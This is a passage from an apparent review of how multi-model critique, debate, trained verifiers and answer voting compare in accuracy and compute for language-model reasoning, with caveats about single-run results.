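Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory. Messages that agents write from a given text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does, so an agent that used the whole text perfectly would lose nothing by working alone. Real models use long texts imperfectly, so a group may still help. The theorem doesn't cover a critic that runs the proposer's code, because the code's output is new information.

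In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) had one model criticise each step of another's reasoning. With roughly equal compute, this beat a vote among five answers by 5.0 points on science questions and 8.3 on programming problems. But each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison used whichever number of critique rounds had worked best. The science result also looks unreliable because the vote scored 89.9 per cent, less than the 92.8 per cent that the same model achieved with one answer. Critiques could lower scores when the critic was hardly stronger than the model it criticised. On 30 competition problems, one model scored 90.2 per cent alone and at most 80.0 per cent with critiques.

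Training a critic for the task may reduce the compute needed to use it. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained verifier scores two answers, and more are generated only if it rates both as wrong. On competition mathematics, it helped a larger model reach 77 per cent accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that voting used. A builder would also have to count the compute used to train the verifier.

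Voting works only when answers can be matched and counted, which is possible for numbers but not for research plans. For a system that approves or rejects work, the fairer comparison is with spending the critic's budget on a better judge. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, replacing the smaller Qwen judge with the larger one produced about four fifths as much improvement as adding a critic.

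In training, however, Kenton and colleagues needed more steps to reach peak accuracy with debate than without a critic, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Separate models for the two roles would also have doubled the memory needed for weights. But using the extra computation to train the proposer alone would have made it worse, since its accuracy fell as training without a critic continued.
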